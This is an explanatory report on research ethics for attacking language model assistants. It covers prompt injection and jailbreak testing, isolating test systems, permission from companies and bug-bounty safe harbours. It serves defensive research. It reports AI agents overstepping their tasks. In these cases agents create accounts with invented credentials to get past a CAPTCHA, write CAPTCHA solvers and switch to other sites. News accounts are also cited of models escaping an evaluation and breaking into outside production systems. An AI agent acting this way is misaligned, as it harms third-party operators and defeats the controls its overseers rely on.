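# Responsible Conduct in Security Research on Language Model Assistants: Whose Systems to Test, What Data to Use and What to Release

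## Who can be harmed by attack research, and where the rules come from

A language model assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Many assistants also act on what they read, for example by searching files, booking meetings or replying to email. Security researchers attack these products to find flaws before criminals do, and companies use the results to fix the flaws. But this research can also harm people who never agreed to take part. For example, a test message can trigger a real action in a stranger's account, or a published data set can contain a stranger's letters. Three rules prevent much of this harm. Researchers attack only systems they own or have permission to test. They do not use private records, meaning information about real people, or messages by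 them, that those people would not expect researchers to use. They also follow the licences of the data they build on.

### The parts of an assistant, and two ways to attack it

A deployed assistant has five parts, which may belong to five different owners. The model produces text. A provider's servers run the model, typically handling requests from many customers at once. The application gives the model the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the request requires, then carries out any action specified in the model's answer. The application can act on connected accounts, such as a mailbox or a calendar. The fifth part is outside content, the incoming emails and web pages that anybody can write.

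Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The application fetches the messages from the mail host and sends them to the provider's servers along with the request. The model receives the user's request and the text written by strangers as one stretch of text, and models do not reliably tell the two apart. It returns a summary, or perhaps a proposed reply to one of the messages, which the application may then send. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by hiding instructions in text that the assistant will read, and the assistant may follow them as though they came from its user, who is usually the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

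An invented study helps show who can be harmed. A university team wants to know how often an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail. Each of its 200 test cases pairs a user's request with a message that contains a hidden instruction. The team took 120 cases from a released benchmark (a published set of test cases with a scoring method) and wrote the other 80. It runs every case on three models, five times on each because a model's response to the same text can vary between runs. That makes 200 × 3 × 5 = 3,000 runs, of which 1,800 use somebody else's test cases.

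### Who can be hurt, and when

Security researchers call anyone a study might affect a "stakeholder". In *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with the research or have an explicit part in it, from indirect ones, who are affected only by its consequences. They also argue that the problem under study determines who is exposed, while the method determines how. The invented study is about email, so it exposes anyone who writes or receives mail, but whether a particular person is harmed depends on what the team puts in the mailbox and where it runs the tests.

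Attack research can expose people as soon as the team gathers its data. If the team fills the assistant's mailbox with real correspondence, a woman who once wrote to a colleague about her illness becomes part of an attack experiment, and if the team later releases the mailbox, her neighbours can read the letter. The team can also harm the benchmark's owners by posting the 120 borrowed cases alongside its own on looser terms than the owners set, because this gives away their work and nobody can recall the copies. Davis and colleagues' table of typical stakeholders has no row for such owners (the nearest are the research community and private institutions), so a team that relies on the table alone could miss them.

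Running the attacks can also harm companies. For live systems that do not belong to the researchers, the organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading security conferences, list possible harms that include overwriting data, reaching confidential information, and wasting the time of the host organisation's employees. Three thousand short requests cost a large model provider very little in computing, but an engineer's two days spent tracing what looks like a criminal attack are a real expense. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant send mail to an outside address, the operator of the connected mail service may find that other hosts have begun to treat its messages as spam. The harm to users of the live product can be worse, because a stranger's assistant may read a test instruction that the team planted on a public web page and forward the stranger's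 files.

Attack research can also harm the researchers. A provider may close the account that a doctoral student's whole project depends on. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom mentioned legal trouble, harassment over published results, and psychological strain from disturbing material.

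Depending on what a paper reveals and when, publishing it can put real users at risk even if the experiment never touched a real inbox. Criminals read papers, and they may use a flaw before the company can repair it. Withholding the flaw also leaves users at risk, because an attacker may find it independently. USENIX, the association behind another of the four conferences, makes both points in its ethics guidelines for 2026.

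### The Menlo Report

Most of the vocabulary for weighing such harms comes from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), written with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American text on medical and behavioural research ethics, and adds a fourth on law. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces this framework, the field's first for ethics, to a 2009 dispute among network researchers about botnets (networks of hijacked computers that criminals control), particularly over whether a scientist may infiltrate one.

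Under American rules on research ethics, the first question is whether a study involves a "human subject", roughly a living person whom the researcher interacts with or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. Computer scientists often concluded that they studied machines and that the rules did not apply to them. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues proposed asking instead whether the work could harm humans, whatever its formal subject.

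A later case shows why the change was needed. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, to see whether such flaws could get in. They did this without asking the developers who review the code. As Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount, reviewers of the resulting paper advised the team to consult its university's ethics board, which found that the work was not human-subjects research. The developers still objected, and the paper, which the IEEE symposium had accepted, was withdrawn. Volunteers had unknowingly spent their time on an experiment, and asking whether the work was human-subjects research did not reveal that. The same mistake is easy to make when studying an assistant, because the attack targets software and reaches people indirectly, for example through their email.

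The first principle, respect for persons, calls for informed consent and covers people affected by the research even if they are not its targets. A volunteer who lends the team a mailbox therefore cannot consent for everyone whose messages are in it. Under the principle of beneficence, researchers should avoid harm and systematically weigh probable harms against benefits to society, not to their own careers. If the team could answer its question equally well by testing a copy of the assistant on its own machines, this principle rules out attacking the live one.

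Justice concerns who carries the burden of the research, so a team should not pick a small company's assistant merely because nobody there watches for attacks. The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, covers legal diligence, openness about methods and accountability for what happens. It requires the invented team to read the provider's terms and the benchmark's licence before the first run, and to tell readers what it did.

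These principles can conflict. One researcher interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues thought it might be unethical to refuse to cause a little harm when it would do much good. Another would never run a study without the participants' knowledge, because everybody has a right to know that they are taking part. The first was reasoning from beneficence and the second from respect for persons, and the four principles don't specify which should take priority.

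In an early complaint, EPIC (2012), an American privacy organisation, urged the Department of Homeland Security to follow federal privacy statutes instead of adopting the principles in *The Menlo Report*, which it said nobody could enforce and gave individuals few rights. The report does not recommend any enforcement mechanism, so the description is accurate, but the objection is weaker. The statute that EPIC named, the Privacy Act of 1974, governs how federal agencies handle personal data. It would not generally apply to a university team with a test mailbox, so the voluntary principles give such a team guidance that the Act does not.

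The department now marks the report as archived and has not replaced it, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues. The IEEE symposium and the NDSS Symposium still direct authors to it in their 2027 calls for papers. USENIX refers authors for its 2027 meeting to the 2026 guidelines, which offer the four principles as a starting point. ACM CCS, the fourth leading conference, adopted the same guidelines for 2026. Of the 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, Sri Ramulu and colleagues found only 36 that mention the report by name, although 251 contain reasoning that fits one or more of its principles.

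### Law, contracts, conference policy and custom

The Menlo principles help a team to think. The rules that can stop or punish it come from four places.

| Source | Who makes the rules | Whom they bind | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, such as computer-crime, privacy and copyright law | Legislatures and courts | Everyone within their reach | Prosecution, fines, damages |
| Contracts, such as terms of service and data licences | The company or the data's owner | Whoever accepts the terms | A closed account, a lawsuit |
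| Conference policy | The organisers | Authors who submit papers | Rejection |
| Professional custom | Researchers, through habit and argument | Anyone who needs colleagues' trust | Public criticism, loss of cooperation |

Custom is the hardest of these to look up. Most of the researchers Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed had no formal training in ethics. They learned from advisers and colleagues, and many relied on instinct. Still, some customs are well established. Researchers are usually expected to tell those who can fix a flaw before they tell the public, and 257 of the same 1,154 papers mention disclosing flaws.

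University ethics boards do not fit any one row. In the United States they apply a federal rule, so their authority is partly legal, but their approval does not satisfy the other sources of rules, or even the rest of the law. For instance, a board may excuse a team from seeking consent when asking everyone would be impracticable. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues warn that the team may still be liable under privacy and trespass statutes that require permission from the people communicating or from the system's owner. The NDSS organisers also warn authors that a board's exemption may not be enough.

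An act can comply with one source of rules and break another. Suppose, in the invented study, that one model provider's terms of service forbid any attempt to defeat its safeguards. The team goes ahead from its own account, with invented mail and no real recipients. Under its 2026 guidelines, USENIX does not treat such a breach as disqualifying, but it expects authors, at a minimum, to have evaluated the risks of violating the terms and concluded that doing so was appropriate in their circumstances. If the team did this honestly, its paper may meet the conference's policy on the point, but the team has still broken a contract, and the provider may close the account whatever the programme committee decides. Some companies remove the conflict with a safe harbour, a promise not to act against research that keeps to stated conditions. Whether the breach is also a crime depends on the country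 and the facts.

USENIX is more permissive here than the report it recommends, in which Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues tell researchers to identify the contracts and private agreements that apply to their work and to design studies that respect them. They allow an exception when laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, but even then they expect researchers to have a defensible justification and to accept the consequences. In the invented study, the account holder would probably be the first to face consequences.

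## Choosing and isolating the system to attack

The team in the hypothetical email study could attack four kinds of target. It could run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download) on a machine in its own laboratory. It could build an assistant that calls a model on a company's servers. It could open its own accounts with a commercial email assistant and attack those. Or it could send test messages to assistants that strangers already use. Each successive option gives the team less control over the system and puts more people at risk.

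### Who owns each layer

| Target | Model and servers | Application | Connected accounts | Outside content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the team's machine | The team, under the model's licence | The team | The team | The team |
| Self-built assistant calling a provider's model | The provider | The team | The team | The team |
| The team's own accounts on a commercial product | The company or its supplier | The company | The team's data, on the company's service | The team |
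| Someone else's live deployment | The company or its supplier | The company or its customer | Strangers | The team's messages, mixed with everyone else's |

A team that runs a downloaded model on its own machine can freeze the model version, inspect every step and repeat the experiment a year later. This makes it the right place to test whether an attack works at all and whether a change to the application stops it. But companies train their commercial models differently and often add filters, so a result from a downloaded model is weak evidence about a commercial product.

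Calling a provider's model comes closer to testing the company's email product, because customers get the same model. The test still leaves out the company's application, including its standing instructions, screening of incoming mail and confirmation prompts. The team can therefore report how often the model obeyed hidden instructions inside the team's own application, but not that the company's product is vulnerable.

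A test assistant built on a provider's model is only partly the researchers' own, though they often describe it that way because they wrote the application and filled the mailbox. Every run sends attack text to production servers that other customers are using at the same time. The provider's monitoring may register an attempt to hijack somebody's assistant, since nothing in the traffic proves that the mailbox is fake. The provider may also store the text or change the model halfway through the study, and its terms of service apply from the first call. USENIX's 2026 guidelines on testing live services explicitly cover interfaces to otherwise non-public models. A team that submits to USENIX therefore needs to give reviewers an analysis of how its tests might harm the provider, even if it never touched a commercial email product.

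A team that tests a commercial product through its own accounts can see whether an attack works against the full system, including its filters. When an attack fails, the team usually can't tell whether a filter caught the message, the model ignored it, or the company had just updated the product. A new account with thirty invented messages also differs from a mailbox that someone has used for ten years.

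A stranger's deployment has those ten years of mail, along with odd settings and forgotten connections to other services. However, the team cannot reset it after a run, and cannot know whose emails the assistant will read alongside the planted one. An organisation can invite researchers to test its assistant, but the people who write to its staff will not have agreed to the test. Without an invitation, the invented team would struggle to justify this target, since it can answer most of its question on machines where a successful attack hurts nobody.

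Some questions about real deployments can be answered without an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for hidden text aimed at AI programming assistants. The researchers read public data within the site's published rate limits, posted nothing, interacted with no assistant and ran none of the attacks they found against a live system. This method shows what attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed.

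### How a test reaches outsiders by accident

A test on a researcher's own system can still spread to other people's systems. Many assistants now work as agents, in which the model carries out a task over many steps and chooses each action itself. If an agent with open internet access meets an obstacle, it may look for a way around it on somebody else's site.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers built ten websites and sent agents to them about a thousand times to learn which defences detect automated visitors. The tasks involved no third-party systems except the bot-detection services built into the researchers' own pages. In extremely rare cases, agents still visited outside sites. When a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) blocked the agent Skyvern, it sometimes went to the CAPTCHA maker's website and entered made-up credentials to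 create an account. ChatGPT Agent sometimes looked up technical details of its own browser on an external website. The researchers monitored the agents manually, checked that they were not actively harming the outside sites and stood ready to stop them. The harm was probably close to nil, but these agents had harmless tasks. An agent that has just read a hostile instruction could do more harm if it visited an outside site in the same way.

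Outside services can also enter a study unnoticed. *ScrapeBench* (2026) let agents send requests to 1,895 live websites, labelled the traffic "AcademicResearchBot/1.0" so that operators could identify and block it, and left two seconds between trials. Some models fetched pages through third-party reading services instead. A website's operator may then have seen the reading service's name instead of the label, which would defeat the label's purpose.

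The most serious cases come from tests of hacking ability. According to EconoTimes' *How an OpenAI safety test became a real-world cyberattack* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped their constraints during an internal evaluation and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Days later, Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reported on permissive British tests of agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that involved real external systems. According to Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), these tests, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, led to attacks on "real people and organizations". An email assistant that drafts replies can do much less harm than an agent told to hack, but open connections to outside systems are a risk when testing either one.

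A test can also reach outsiders by email. If the hidden instruction is for the assistant to forward a file to an address the team made up, that address may belong to somebody.

Outsiders can also enter a test by accident. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) studied how AI search tools retrieve web pages by putting harmless synthetic pages on two of the researchers' own servers. The public could reach the servers, so unrelated visitors appeared in the logs, and the researchers analysed only requests that carried their own tags. Filtering the logs is enough when the pages are harmless, but pages that contain hidden instructions could hijack a visitor's assistant, so the invented team should keep them off the public internet.

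USENIX asks researchers to take responsibility for harm they discover only afterwards. But it considers it unethical for researchers to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then document how to avoid it in future. After the events of summer 2026, a team can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen an agent straying.

### Building the isolation

To isolate the system, the team first needs accounts on both sides of the attack. One mailbox is the victim's, a second sends the hostile messages, and a third receives whatever the assistant forwards when it follows the hidden instructions. All three can be on a mail server inside the laboratory, under a domain the team has registered or a name that internet standards reserve for testing. The victim's address book should contain only the team's addresses, because an assistant that misreads an instruction may choose a recipient from it. The messages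 should be synthetic.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked five open-source agents that operate a phone for its user, and found every one vulnerable to at least six of their seven attacks. They used their own test devices and dedicated accounts, sent messages only to their own test accounts and moved money only between their own wallets. In one demonstration they took control of the computer that steers the phone and only wrote the name of a folder into a file, which proved they had control as well as real damage would have.

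Yet owning both accounts in a conversation doesn't give a team control of the services between them. That demonstration used WeChat, so a message between two test accounts would normally pass through the company's servers. Three of the five agents also relied on OpenAI's models. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments involved no production systems, which is a fair description of the phones but not of all the services they relied on.

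The assistant should run on a disposable machine, usually a container or virtual machine that the team can delete and rebuild from a saved image. Each run should start from a fresh copy because a successful attack may leave something behind. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily material can carry over between runs, even in a careful study. The researchers tested whether honeypots, decoys planted to attract attackers, could divert AI agents from vulnerable web applications. They ran the applications in disposable containers on their own host, and nobody outside was at risk. But they used a single copy of the attacking program throughout two of the experiments, and it had a memory. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, its tools returned records of other tasks, and in 22 of those runs the records came from an earlier attempt on the same flaw. In an email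 study, the leftover might be a hidden instruction that takes effect ten runs later and leads the team to score that run wrongly.

Next comes the network. The safest default is to block all outgoing traffic and then permit a short list of exceptions. Roh and colleagues put the attacking program on internal networks whose only exit was a proxy, a relay that permitted connections to one internet name, that of the model provider. A companion program sent every other connection to a dead end and logged it, including attempts to look up an address. Before each arm of the experiment they checked that:

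- the program could reach the model provider, and only through the proxy;
- it could reach the intended target;
- it could not reach external hosts;
- the log recorded its blocked attempts.

A hurried team would skip the last check. Without it, they couldn't tell whether an empty log meant that the agent never tried to leave or that the logging was broken.

A laboratory firewall does not stop the web searches or program execution that some providers run on their own machines. The request leaves through the permitted connection to the provider, which then contacts the outside site. The team therefore has to switch these tools off in the settings. Roh and colleagues restricted the attacking program's network access and also disabled its search and page-fetching tools.

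A stricter arrangement is to run the agent's actions in an environment with no outside network connection. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents could misuse programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and heaters. The researchers owned the four commercial controllers and loaded them with programs written for the benchmark. The controllers sat on an isolated network with no path to production systems or the internet. The tanks and heaters were simulated, so a successful attack did not overheat any real equipment. The agents' commands ran in a sealed environment, and a separate program on the host passed the models' choices in and the results back out. Since the models included commercial ones such as GPT 5.5, the calls to them must have left the laboratory by another route. The invented team could likewise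 give a connection to the part of its application that calls the model and isolate the part that opens mail and carries out actions.

The team also has to guard against actions it could not undo, such as sending, deleting and paying. In a self-built assistant, it can replace the real "send" function with a stand-in that records the request and returns an ordinary confirmation. This doesn't affect the measurement, because an attack has succeeded once the assistant tries to send the file. On a commercial product the real function runs, and the team's only protection is to own every account that could receive the file.

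Rate limits protect the system receiving the requests when something goes wrong. In one of Roh and colleagues' runs, the attacking program sent 31,409 requests to a nonexistent page within 133 seconds, or about 236 a second. A container on the researchers' own host can handle that, but a small company's website might have gone down. Zhou and colleagues put request-rate limits in the agents' instructions and also ended each run after at most 100 actions. The cap is more reliable because a model can ignore an instruction, so it is better to enforce the rate limit in the proxy as well.

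A stop rule, written before the first run, lists the events that halt the study and the people who may halt it. For the invented team, the events might be a connection that reaches an address off the list, a message arriving anywhere the team does not control, a warning from a provider, or spending above a fixed sum. A blocked attempt to reach outside the test system need not halt the study, but someone should read the log the same day. A person can monitor short sessions, but if the tests run overnight, the software has to stop them automatically.

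To clean up, the team revokes the keys that give access to the provider, closes the accounts it opened with outside companies, removes any planted pages and deletes the machines, keeping the logs it needs for the paper. It should then check that the removal worked. When Roh and colleagues built a new set of test applications, they counted a task as complete only if no container, network or storage volume remained after its removal.

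### Live services without consent

USENIX does not forbid experiments on live systems whose owners have not agreed, but it expects researchers to analyse first what could go wrong for the provider, including computing costs, staff time and corrupted data, and for the service's ordinary users. Researchers should look for ways to reduce even small risks, by considering other methods "even if these are more difficult to carry out" and by scaling the experiment down. The paper should explain why the experiment was necessary, which risks remained and why the team could not remove them. An earlier, similar experiment does not automatically justify a new one. USENIX also notes in its guidelines that the most ethical course is sometimes not to do the research.

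*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard these demands are to meet on live websites. It tests whether agents can complete everyday chores, such as placing orders, booking appointments and applying for jobs, through 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. The benchmark tests competence and is not an attack, but security researchers could be tempted to borrow its safety method. For each task, a person first worked through the site and identified the final request, the one that would place the order or send the application. When an agent later issued a matching request, the software captured and blocked it before it reached the site.

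The method blocked the annotated request in every human reference run and wrongly blocked no ordinary navigation. The agents completed 1,224 runs, and 111 of those triggered the block. The researchers also audited 177,687 other requests of types that can change data on a server. Nearly all were advertising and tracking traffic, or technical exchanges that only read data. The researchers inspected by hand the 464 that contained words such as "submit" or "checkout" and concluded that none had caused an irreversible side effect of the task. They call the result a "task-scoped safety envelope" and say it does not make arbitrary browsing free of side effects.

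Agents could still do a lot on live sites despite the block. In a task on Doodle, a scheduling site, an agent created an account before it reached the blocked request, and a fake account is a small but real change to a company's service. Some agents moved to other platforms. One turned a rental application meant for the property site Zillow into a contact message on a different site, which the block would not have caught because it looked only for the request annotated for the task. On Airbnb, an agent took 1,204 actions before the 30-minute limit ended its run. As far as the ethics section shows, the operators of the 144 sites had not agreed to these actions.

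Zhang and colleagues write that their materials are not intended for bypassing anti-bot systems. Their scoring criteria contradict this, because an agent blocked by a CAPTCHA is supposed to try to solve it and is marked as failing if it cannot. One agent sent artificial touch and mouse events to Zillow's check, and another spent part of its time writing a program to solve the CAPTCHA on Overleaf, a document-editing site.

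For *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), researchers sent an agent through the live pages where data brokers let people request their own records, to look for manipulative design. The agent stopped before submitting anything and sent no personal data. If a CAPTCHA blocked it, the researchers recorded a failure and moved on. They also refused to disguise the agent's traffic. They accepted that this limited what the study could cover. That seems the right decision, since a CAPTCHA is a clear sign that an operator doesn't want automated visitors.

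Blocking only the final request has another weakness in an attack study. ClawBench can do it because somebody knows in advance which request completes the task. A hijacked assistant may do something nobody anticipated, so there is no single request to annotate, and the invented team's block could miss a harmful one. Blocking all requests except a few permitted ones is more work, but it does not depend on predicting what the assistant will do.

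### Does a copy give the right answer?

The serious objection to self-owned targets is that testing them may produce misleading results. A copy lacks the production filters, which could make attacks look more successful than they are. It also lacks real users' configurations, such as a forgotten connection to a payment account, and this might make attacks look less successful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that commercial phone agents may have undocumented defences that the five open-source agents in their study lack. ClawBench also offers some support for the objection. Its best model completed 33.3% of the live tasks, far below that model's results on established benchmarks that mostly use controlled copies. However, the tasks also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of live sites.

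Zhou and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they ran the same four simulated processes with both software and real controllers. Agents achieved sustained physical impact in 30 of 60 runs on the software controllers (50.0%) and in 75 of 240 on the real ones (31.3%). Testing only the software controllers would have overstated the success rate on real ones by almost 19 percentage points.

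The copy was a poor guide to whether an agent could get in, but a fairly good guide to what happened next. The software controllers all used one communication protocol, while the agents had to work out a suitable client for each of the real ones. Every run on the software version got as far as changing a value that the process depended on, compared with 57.1% on the real controllers. Among the runs that got that far, the success rates were close, at 50.0% for the software and 54.7% for the real controllers. An email study that uses a self-built assistant might well have a similar limitation. It can show what a model does with a hostile message that it has read, but not whether the company's filters would have let the message through.

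The best reply to the objection is to test in stages, with fewer and gentler tests as the exposure grows. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* is a good model. The researchers ran their main experiments on their own servers through paid accounts, so the errors and endless redirects they provoked affected only their own machines. For consumer apps, a researcher typed in every question by hand. After these tests, they checked whether the findings held on public websites, where they only read content. In one such check, they requested a few files that each site announces to visitors and asked each AI service about each file once, so a site received at most one extra request per service.

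The invented team could likewise develop its cases on an open-weight model and run the full set through its own assistant. If the company's rules or a bug bounty allow it, the team could finish by trying perhaps ten cases by hand on a commercial product, using its own account.

A single success proves that the product can fail, but ten failed attempts do not prove that it is safe. When Roh and colleagues saw no break-ins in 31 valid runs, they calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 11.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The same formula, 1 − 0.025^(1/n) for n runs without a success, gives about 31% for ten. If all ten attempts fail, the team can report that result, but it cannot claim that the product resists the attack. A larger test would narrow the range, and the company is the right party to ask for one.

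### How large a test the question needs

To scale a study down, researchers need to know its full size. The invented study has 3,000 runs (200 cases, three models, five repeats). Each run takes several model calls because the assistant calls the model again after every action, such as listing the inbox or opening a message. At six calls per run, the study needs 18,000 calls, which take ten hours at a limit of 30 calls a minute. If one of the three models is open-weight and runs in the laboratory, outside providers receive only 12,000 of those calls.

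The team can also calculate how much the five repeats reduce sampling error. Suppose a model obeys the hidden instruction in 30% of runs, and half of the variation comes from differences between cases and half from chance differences between runs of the same case. The total variance is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 0.105 from each source. With n cases and r repeats of each case, the standard error (the typical sampling error) of that model's success rate is √((0.105 + 0.105/r)/n).

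| Plan for three models | Runs | Model calls | Time at 30 calls a minute | Standard error for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 20 cases, run once | 60 | 360 | 12 minutes | 10.2 points |
| 200 cases, three repeats | 1,800 | 10,800 | 6 hours | 2.6 points |
| 200 cases, five repeats | 3,000 | 18,000 | 10 hours | 2.5 points |

On these assumptions, going from three repeats to five adds 7,200 calls and improves the precision by about a tenth of a percentage point. The team should probably drop the two extra repeats if it wants only an average for each model. Wanting to report how unpredictable individual cases are is a reason to keep them, and the paper should state that reason.

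The pilot can test the arrangements, though it is far too small to estimate a success rate. The team can check whether the outgoing block holds, whether the stand-in "send" function records what it should, and whether clean-up leaves anything behind. The team can also measure the number of calls per run. If that turns out to be nine instead of six, the full study with five repeats grows to 27,000 calls and 15 hours, and the team can cut repeats or cases before sending most of that traffic.

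## Getting permission to test a company's assistant

The invented study ends with a few messages that the team sends by hand to a commercial email assistant. The team owns both mailboxes, but the assistant runs on the company's machines, and the team accepted the company's terms when it opened the accounts. It also accepted the terms of the model providers that receive thousands of calls in the main experiment. Any of these companies may forbid or permit such tests, but often a company has published nothing that clearly does either.

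### From the published policy to a written answer

Many companies list their security contact in a file named security.txt, at a standard address on their website. OpenAI's file, for example, links to the company's page on Bugcrowd (a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies) and to a disclosure policy, and gives an email address. If a company has no such file, the team can search Bugcrowd and its competitor HackerOne, then the company's site.

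The team then has to check whether the policy covers the product and whether it covers the type of flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, surveyed 264 AI companies and found that one, Skroutz, lists its chatbot as out of scope. "Out of scope" usually means that the company will not pay for a report. It does not necessarily forbid the test, but a safe harbour often covers only what is in scope, so a team that tests anything else can rely only on the ordinary terms.

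Those terms usually come in two documents, the terms of service and a usage policy. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model, and that breaking it also breaks the terms of service. The invented team should look for clauses on bypassing safeguards, automated access, false account details and publishing test results. It should also check which contract applies, since a university's agreement with a provider may differ from the one a student accepts on a website.

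If the documents leave it unclear whether the test is allowed, the team should ask in writing. In the letter, it should name the researchers and the accounts, give the dates, and explain that it will send about ten messages with invented content between two mailboxes it owns. It should also describe the type of attack in a sentence, mention the plan to publish, and ask directly whether the company permits the test. It is better to write to the security contact than to customer support, whose staff probably have no authority to agree. The team does not have permission if nobody replies or if the reply only thanks it for its interest.

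If researchers ask for permission, the company may refuse, and testing after a refusal looks much worse than testing under a vague clause. But if the company agrees, it can tell its monitoring staff what the traffic is, so that no engineer spends two days tracing it. For a small test, that benefit seems worth the risk of a refusal.

Finally, the team saves a dated copy of every policy, contract and reply, and checks the web pages again just before the first run, because companies often revise these texts. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to 46 companies' policies between 2018 and August 2025. At the time of their survey, OpenAI offered only a separate, unpaid channel for reporting most AI flaws, on the grounds that such flaws cannot be "fixed directly", but seven months later it was paying for reports of some of them.

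### How many companies have rules for AI flaws

Piao and colleagues drew their sample from the market-analysis firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. They searched security.txt files, bounty platforms and the web for each company's policy, and collected 168 documents. They divided these into elements such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, then coded every passage about AI. Two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce).

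| Finding | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel for reporting flaws | 96 | All 264 companies | 36% |
| Policy mentions AI flaws or products | 48 | All 264 companies | 18% |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 | The 14 policies that mention it | 71% |
| Jailbreaks in scope | 3 | The 11 policies that mention them | 27% |

The 71% is easy to misread, since only ten companies, about 4% of the sample, explicitly accept prompt injection. The others may still fix such flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, does not mention AI flaws in its policy, yet it has patched one that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code.

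Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" ones, typically model providers, state which AI reports they accept or at least where to send them. Another 115 are "silent", meaning they take security reports but have not updated their policies to address AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", a harsh label for most of them, since seven refuse AI reports outright and the other 96 have no reporting channel that the researchers could find.

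Makers of AI applications usually say nothing on the subject, so the invented team, whose target is an email product, should expect to write that letter. The team would be more likely to find a safe harbour at a company whose policy mentions AI, since about two-thirds of those policies contain one, compared with 18% of the others.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, introduced in January 2026, is standard wording for companies that run programmes on the platform. "We" in the statement refers to the company that adopts it and owns the assistant, because HackerOne cannot make promises on another company's behalf.

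The protection applies to "Good Faith AI Research", which the statement defines as testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome. To qualify, researchers must also design the work to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use the results primarily to make the system or its users safer.

Most of this wording follows the US Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith security research, which Longpre and colleagues quote, but two of HackerOne's changes help AI researchers. The department's definition covers only security flaws, whereas HackerOne's "unintended outcome" could include a model giving dangerous advice. The department also requires researchers to access the computer "solely" for good-faith purposes. HackerOne omits "solely", which helps a doctoral student who also wants a publication.

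A company that adopts the statement makes three promises:

- It waives any part of its terms of service or usage policies that would interfere with the research, "on a limited basis".
- It will not sue the researcher or report them for the research, even if they bypassed technical measures that protect the assistant.
- If somebody else takes legal action, it will on request take steps to make known that the research was in good faith, as far as it has the information.

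These promises have conditions that are easy to overlook. The company must own or control the system, and the researcher must report the work while the programme is active. If all ten of the invented team's attempts fail, the team has no flaw to report, but it should still send the company a short account because the promises may not cover unreported work.

The company also does not promise to keep the account open. The waiver may remove the company's contractual reason for closing the account, but an automated abuse filter can still suspend it. The team should ask the company to mark the team's accounts as test accounts before testing starts.

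HackerOne's examples of conduct that may not count as good faith include withholding findings until somebody pays, damaging systems unnecessarily, extracting sensitive data, and reverse engineering or copying a system to create a competing product. An attack on an email assistant comes close to extracting sensitive data, because it usually counts as successful when a file leaves the mailbox, but no sensitive data leaves if the file is synthetic. HackerOne tells researchers to contact the company before they act if they are in doubt.

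### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a programme to the public for reports of harmful behaviour that may not qualify as a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It suits a study of prompt injection well because the first item on its list is an attacker's text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The list includes the browser product, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products". OpenAI also accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material.

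According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, any account used as a victim must be a test account that the researcher owns, and the tests must not risk damage to real accounts. A team that has properly isolated its tests already meets both conditions. OpenAI must also be able to address the flaw with clear steps, so a general complaint that the model is easy to manipulate would not qualify.

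The hijack has to work at least 50% of the time. The invented team runs each case five times, which is too few to establish that. A case that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 16% chance of succeeding in at least three of five, and so appearing to meet the threshold by luck. The team should repeat any promising case on the actual product, perhaps 20 times. A 30% case has about a 5% chance of succeeding in at least ten of 20 runs.

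An attack that falls below the threshold can still be dangerous. One that works one time in ten would earn no reward under this rule, but a criminal who tried it on 20 people would have an 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI presumably set the threshold high enough for its engineers to tell whether a fix has worked. The team can still report a less reliable attack to OpenAI without expecting a reward.

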